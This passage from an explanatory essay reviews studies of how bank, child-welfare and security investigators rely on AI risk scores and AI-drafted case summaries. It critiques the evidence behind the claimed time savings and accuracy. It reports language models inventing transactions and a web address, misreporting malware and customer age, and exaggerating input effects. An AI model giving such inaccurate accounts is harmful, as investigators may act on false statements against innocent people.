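Data protection law could matter sooner. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case concerned loans, and courts would have to decide how far its reasoning extends to fraud alerts. But if a bank rejects customers because of an outside firm's fraud score, an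 investigator's signature on each case may not show that a person made the decision. The bank would need evidence of how investigators reach their verdicts, which their rate of agreement with the score cannot provide.

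## What investigators say and do at work

Watching investigators work and asking them about it is the most direct way to learn how they reach their verdicts. Gerlings and Constantiou did this over two years at a European bank that was testing a model on its money-laundering alerts. Gerlings attended daily meetings, read emails and chat messages, and held 23 interviews with investigators, coordinators, developers, model validators and risk managers. Constantiou later analysed the material as an outsider, looking for patterns that Gerlings might miss from being so close to the project.

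A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, scored the alerts from 1 to 100. The bank tried two ways of using the scores.

### Design A: closing the lowest scores unseen

In design A, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts without investigators seeing them. This cut investigators' workload by about 20% and left them with more complex alerts on average. In the example queue, closing a fifth of the thousand alerts would mean closing 200 of the 800 with low scores. If real cases were as common among those 200 as among the rest of the 800, the model would close two or three real cases, though it should close fewer if the score ranks alerts well.

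The bank had some protection against selective labels because a dedicated team checked the closed alerts. But the team knew the model had classified these alerts as harmless. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw such verdicts missed far more of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared.

One data scientist said the model was meant to be "completely invisible to investigators", although investigators had often said they would like to understand it better. The bank reasoned that investigators did not need to understand decisions about alerts they would never handle.

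Closed alerts could come back when a case team merged them with others into one case. An investigator who closes an alert writes a comment explaining why, but an alert closed by the model has only a score. A case team that finds only a score of 4 may have to investigate the alert again, which one investigator called the main risk. Auditors could also ask for reasons, and a data scientist admitted that the bank might not be able to explain fully why the model closed some alerts and not others.

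### Design B: showing a low, medium or high label

In design B, investigators saw whether the model rated an alert low, medium or high, then decided themselves whether to close or escalate it. One of them had never looked closely at the numbers but said of the label, "This influences me quite a bit." Another thought the label might help some colleagues decide, but might also bias their judgement.

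Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that investigators put less work into low-scored alerts and more into high-scored ones. This is plausible, but they do not report how long investigators spent on each alert or how many records they opened. The interviews are good evidence that the score has some influence on effort, but much weaker evidence of how much. People may not notice that a score influences them, or may not want to admit it. Many of the 23 interviews were also with people who never investigate alerts.

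The scores could also waste time. One coordinator, who could not recall any document explaining them, asked what a low score meant. There was also a worry that investigators would "spend time scratching their heads" over a high one. The bank had introduced the scores to shorten the time between an alert and a report to the authorities, and puzzling over them would lengthen it. A sentence beside the label might easily clear up part of the confusion by explaining that the score measures how unusual an alert is, and that an unusual customer may be honest.

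Design B also moved responsibility from the model's developers and data scientists, who answered for its mistakes when it closed alerts, to the investigators, who answered for every closure when it only labelled them. The developers had a monitoring system that showed how well the model was performing and whether its data had changed, but the investigators had little more than the label. An investigator who closed an alert labelled high would have to defend that decision without knowing why the model had labelled it high. If McLaughlin and Spiess are right about fear of blame, some would escalate the alert to be safe.

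Gerlings and Constantiou found no sign of algorithm aversion among investigators or coordinators in either design, and suggest that staff had little reason to distrust a model that reduced their work. The bank therefore did not need a campaign to increase these investigators' trust in the model.

### Hide the score or explain it

The researchers propose that the bank fix design B by either removing the score from the investigators' screen or adding an explanation in terms that investigators use in their own work.

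Coordinators wanted to keep the score because they used it to hand out the most promising alerts first. When one heard that an update might remove it, the coordinator replied, "No, it is important! Don't take it away." The bank could meet that need by showing the score only to coordinators, but the order of the list might still reveal it to investigators. Investigators who always receive the highest-scoring alerts first will soon learn to be suspicious of the alerts at the top. Shuffling each investigator's list would prevent this, and the order matters little if the investigator will finish the whole list by the deadline anyway.

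Hiding the score would also remove any help it gives. The two experiments with a retailer's fraud analysts had conflicting results on whether seeing a score made their decisions more accurate or less.

An explanation would have to fit how investigators think. One investigator described looking at where a customer lives, which shops the customer uses and what the usual pattern is, and was unsure whether the model considered any of this. A data scientist said the team had an explanation that would satisfy an auditor but would not help an investigator. Gerlings and Constantiou nevertheless mention LIME and similar lists of inputs as one possibility. Such lists seem a poor fit with their interviews and did not improve the decisions of the retailer's analysts. A sentence such as "this account normally receives one salary a month, but received 14 transfers from strangers last week" would be closer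 to what investigators asked for, and they could check it.

The study did not measure the accuracy of decisions in either design, so it cannot show which remedy would work. It mentions that the bank's own experiments found a positive effect on alert handling, but gives no figures for the quality of the verdicts. The investigator who was influenced "quite a bit" may have decided better as a result. A useful score should encourage investigators to look harder at alerts with a high label. This becomes a problem only if they neglect real cases with low labels or talk themselves into suspecting honest customers.

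### When child-welfare screeners set the score aside

While the bank's investigators described how a score swayed them, staff at the Allegheny County child-protection hotline had more to say about resisting one. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the county's risk score, and two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Staff thought aloud as they worked, which may have made them more deliberate than usual.

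The tool had been in use for about five years but was still a source of tension. Many workers saw it as a missed opportunity to complement their own abilities. Kawakami and colleagues found that four things guided how far workers relied on it:

- what they knew about a family that the model did not
- what they believed the tool could and could not do compared with themselves
- pressure from the organisation
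- differences between what the tool predicts and what they had to decide

The best reason to disregard a risk score is having relevant information that the model lacks. The hotline's records suggest that screeners often sensibly disregarded scores that were wrong.

Workers' beliefs about the tool are less reliable. It uses hundreds of pieces of data, so nobody could work out from the score alone what produced it. One worker quoted by Cheng and colleagues said that someone's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be right, but a worker who doesn't know how much the imprisonment raised the score can't know how much to discount the score. If it accounted for ten points of a score of 19, the worker would have good reason to reconsider the score, but if it accounted for only one, ignoring the score would be a mistake.

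A more basic problem is that the tool estimates whether a child will later enter foster care, while a screener must decide whether today's allegation needs an investigation. The two can disagree when a family has a high long-term risk but a trivial new allegation, and a better prediction of foster care would not settle that disagreement.

The organisation's own messages about the score also conflicted. Allegheny County DHS (2024) states that screeners always keep the discretion to treat the score as one part of a wider view of risk. Yet one of its aims for the tool is to make screeners more consistent in how they use data, and De-Arteaga and colleagues describe its guidelines as strongly encouraging investigation of the highest-scoring cases. Screeners must also take an extra step to close a call with a mandatory flag, but not to agree with the score. Supervisors see the score and the screener's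 recommendation together, so they are not the independent second readers that Berger and colleagues' procedure requires.

*Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, a page from the Auckland University of Technology research centre CSDA, gives a more favourable account. It summarises an article that presents the tool as an example of human-centred design and credits the agency's leadership with part of its success. Both accounts could be true, since leaders can introduce a tool carefully and still leave the people who use it every day dissatisfied.

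The bank's investigators may have been less resistant to the label because they had less information that the model lacked. They start with transactions, which the model also uses, whereas a screener has just heard a caller describe a child, and that feels like knowledge no database could contain. The bank's staff had also used their model for a much shorter time, during a test.

### An AI companion that drafts security reports

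Some newer systems write a summary of the case instead of giving only a risk score. A summary can spare an investigator much of the evidence gathering, but it also determines which facts the investigator reads first. It may contain a dozen statements, any of which could be wrong, and it may omit an important fact.

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two doctoral researchers joined a university's security operations centre as Tier 1 analysts, learned the job and built an AI companion to do the repetitive parts. Given a ticket (the record of an alert), the companion searches the network's logs, checks suspicious addresses against threat databases and identifies the device involved. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It cannot change anything in the systems it searches, and the analyst decides what to file.

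Managers allowed only experienced analysts to use it. From late April to the end of July 2026, six of them chose to use it on 108 tickets, and three of the six handled 100 of these. The researchers compared each draft with the report that the analyst filed. Analysts reused at least some of the text on 98 tickets (91%) but kept the companion's recommendation on only 74 (69%) and its verdict on 72 (67%). The published counts imply the following breakdown of verdicts:

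| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst said benign | Analyst said uncertain | Analyst said malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The researchers say these changes ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. But analysts made the verdict less serious in 34 of their 36 changes, and they accepted all 38 of the companion's benign verdicts. Those 38 may all have been correct, since most tickets at such a desk are harmless, but nobody independently reinvestigated them to find out.

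Analysts made many of the changes using knowledge that the companion lacked. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that they changed to benign, 15 involved a connection through a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Each one looked odd by itself, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set up such connections. Knowing this base rate is useful, though it could also lead an analyst to dismiss the rare connection that an attacker had set up.

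On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reason, but a supervisor who reads only the report will not know there was any doubt.

Analysts rarely used the companion until the researchers made its work easier to check. At first it described its findings in words, and analysts used it on three tickets in about four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. By the last four weeks of the deployment, analysts were using it on 48% of all tickets, although other improvements and growing familiarity probably contributed. The companion's language model could produce only text, so it could not have invented a screenshot. As in the maze experiments, people could check the output with little effort.

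A screenshot can confirm a fact without supporting the conclusion drawn from it. On one ticket, the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background. The companion looked up the malware in a threat database and wrongly reported it as being on the computer under investigation. A genuine screenshot of the database page would not have made that claim true. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

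The researchers also found one invented detail, a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst caught it by asking the companion where the address had come from. The researchers take this as a sign of vigilance, but analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. One case is also too few to estimate how often analysts would catch such errors, and the researchers did not plant any to test them.

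The reported time saving of 30% to 50% is largely the analysts' opinion, because the study measured only how long tickets took with the companion. The three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes with it. The first estimated that tickets took 10 to 20 minutes without it, the second about 15, and the third 8 for a routine ticket or 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, which would make the saving look smaller than it was, but analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion and may have picked the easier ones.

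By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This suggests the tool was useful, but it is also concerning. Most analysts at the centre are students who are there partly to learn, and they may get less practice at investigating on their own.

### Turning SHAP lists into red flags

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a money-mule detection system built by staff at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. A model scores each customer, SHAP identifies the ten inputs that most affected the score, and a language model turns these into a few "red flags" in plain English. Earlier versions showed analysts charts of the SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret.

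The bank's three analysts said in feedback sessions that the texts took less effort to read, drew attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor, and helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. These are opinions, since the paper does not compare how long the analysts took with and without the texts. A misleading text could also lead an analyst not to start a full investigation that was needed.

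The main measured result is that analysts confirmed 89% of alerts, up from 61% under the old rules. But an alert counts as confirmed when an analyst judges it to be real after seeing the score and the text. If the text makes analysts more willing to judge someone a mule, the share will rise even if the model is no better than the old rules. Persuasion seems unlikely to explain the whole rise of 28 percentage points, but it could explain some of it. The analysts' verdicts also become training data for later models, so any such effect could carry over to them.

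In a separate test of the texts' quality, evaluators rated the output of three language models on 20 alerts without knowing which model had written each text. The model the bank chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. Errors across the three models included exaggerating an input's effect, sometimes tenfold, and misinterpreting the ratio of incoming to outgoing money.

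All 20 alerts were about confirmed mules, so this test could not show what the system writes about an honest customer. The system is instructed to identify suspicious patterns that explain the score, and it could probably find some in almost any account. Of the two published examples, one treats a high recent transaction value as a warning sign and the other treats a low total value as one.

The first example also appears to contain a mistake. It says that the "entity" has existed for over 32 years and may be using established accounts for crime. The customer's age is the most influential input in the scoring model, so the language model may well have misreported that age as the length of the banking relationship. The analyst confirmed the customer as a mule, perhaps correctly, but this does not show that the analyst noticed the error. Bank staff review the texts periodically, but the paper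 reports no test of whether analysts catch errors in them while working on alerts.

### Drafting the report to the authorities

A system can also write the final report on a suspicious customer. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, first gave raw case data to general language models. The drafts were reasonable for simple cases, but in complex ones the models invented transactions and other events, even when told to add nothing. Checking and correcting the drafts took all the time the models had saved.

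The researchers then built a system that divides the work among several AI agents, including one that checks the finished draft against the data. Investigators edit the draft before filing it. According to the paper, drafts are 70% complete on average and save investigators around 61% of their time.

Both figures are average ratings converted to percentages, not measurements of completeness or time. Six investigators rated the drafts from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the averages by five. The average rating for time saved was 3.06, almost exactly the middle of the scale. By this method, even the lowest possible rating would appear as a 20% saving. The paper's claim of "perfect accuracy" for the part of the system that detects unusual locations is also based on an average rating, in this case 5 out of 5.

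These ratings suggest that experienced investigators found the drafts moderately useful. Naik and colleagues do not report comparing how long investigators took with and without a draft, or testing whether they noticed false statements in one. The second omission matters more because the early experiments had shown that language models invent events, and a false transaction in a report could send the police after the wrong person.

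### Testing whether investigators notice a wrong summary

None of these three studies gave people wrong summaries to see how many they would catch. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study by Kramer and others in which 18 analysts worked with 50 real security incidents. Fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained factual errors, while summaries that people wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read. These findings are good reason to expect mistakes, but they do not show how often people relying on a summary would notice them.

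A bank could find out by using old cases whose outcomes it knows. Some investigators would get an accurate summary, some a summary with a planted mistake, and some only the file. Given Bono's results, the mistakes should include both false grounds for suspicion and false reassurance, such as a statement that someone has verified the source of the money. Some summaries should leave out an important fact.

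Software can do some of the checking. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that requires a language model to cite a source for each important claim and to list evidence that is missing or contradicts its recommendation. The system also changes a key fact, such as by removing a link to a high-risk company, and checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly. On synthetic alerts, it scored 0.98 for valid citations but 0.88 for evidence support, which suggests that some genuine citations did not support the claims attached to them.

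Listing contrary evidence could balance a summary that otherwise contains only red flags. But the system can consider only the evidence its search finds. If the search misses the record of a house sale, the customer's large deposit may look unexplained even though every citation in the summary is valid. An investigator couldn't tell from the summary alone that the record was missing, and would have to open the file or phone the customer to find out.
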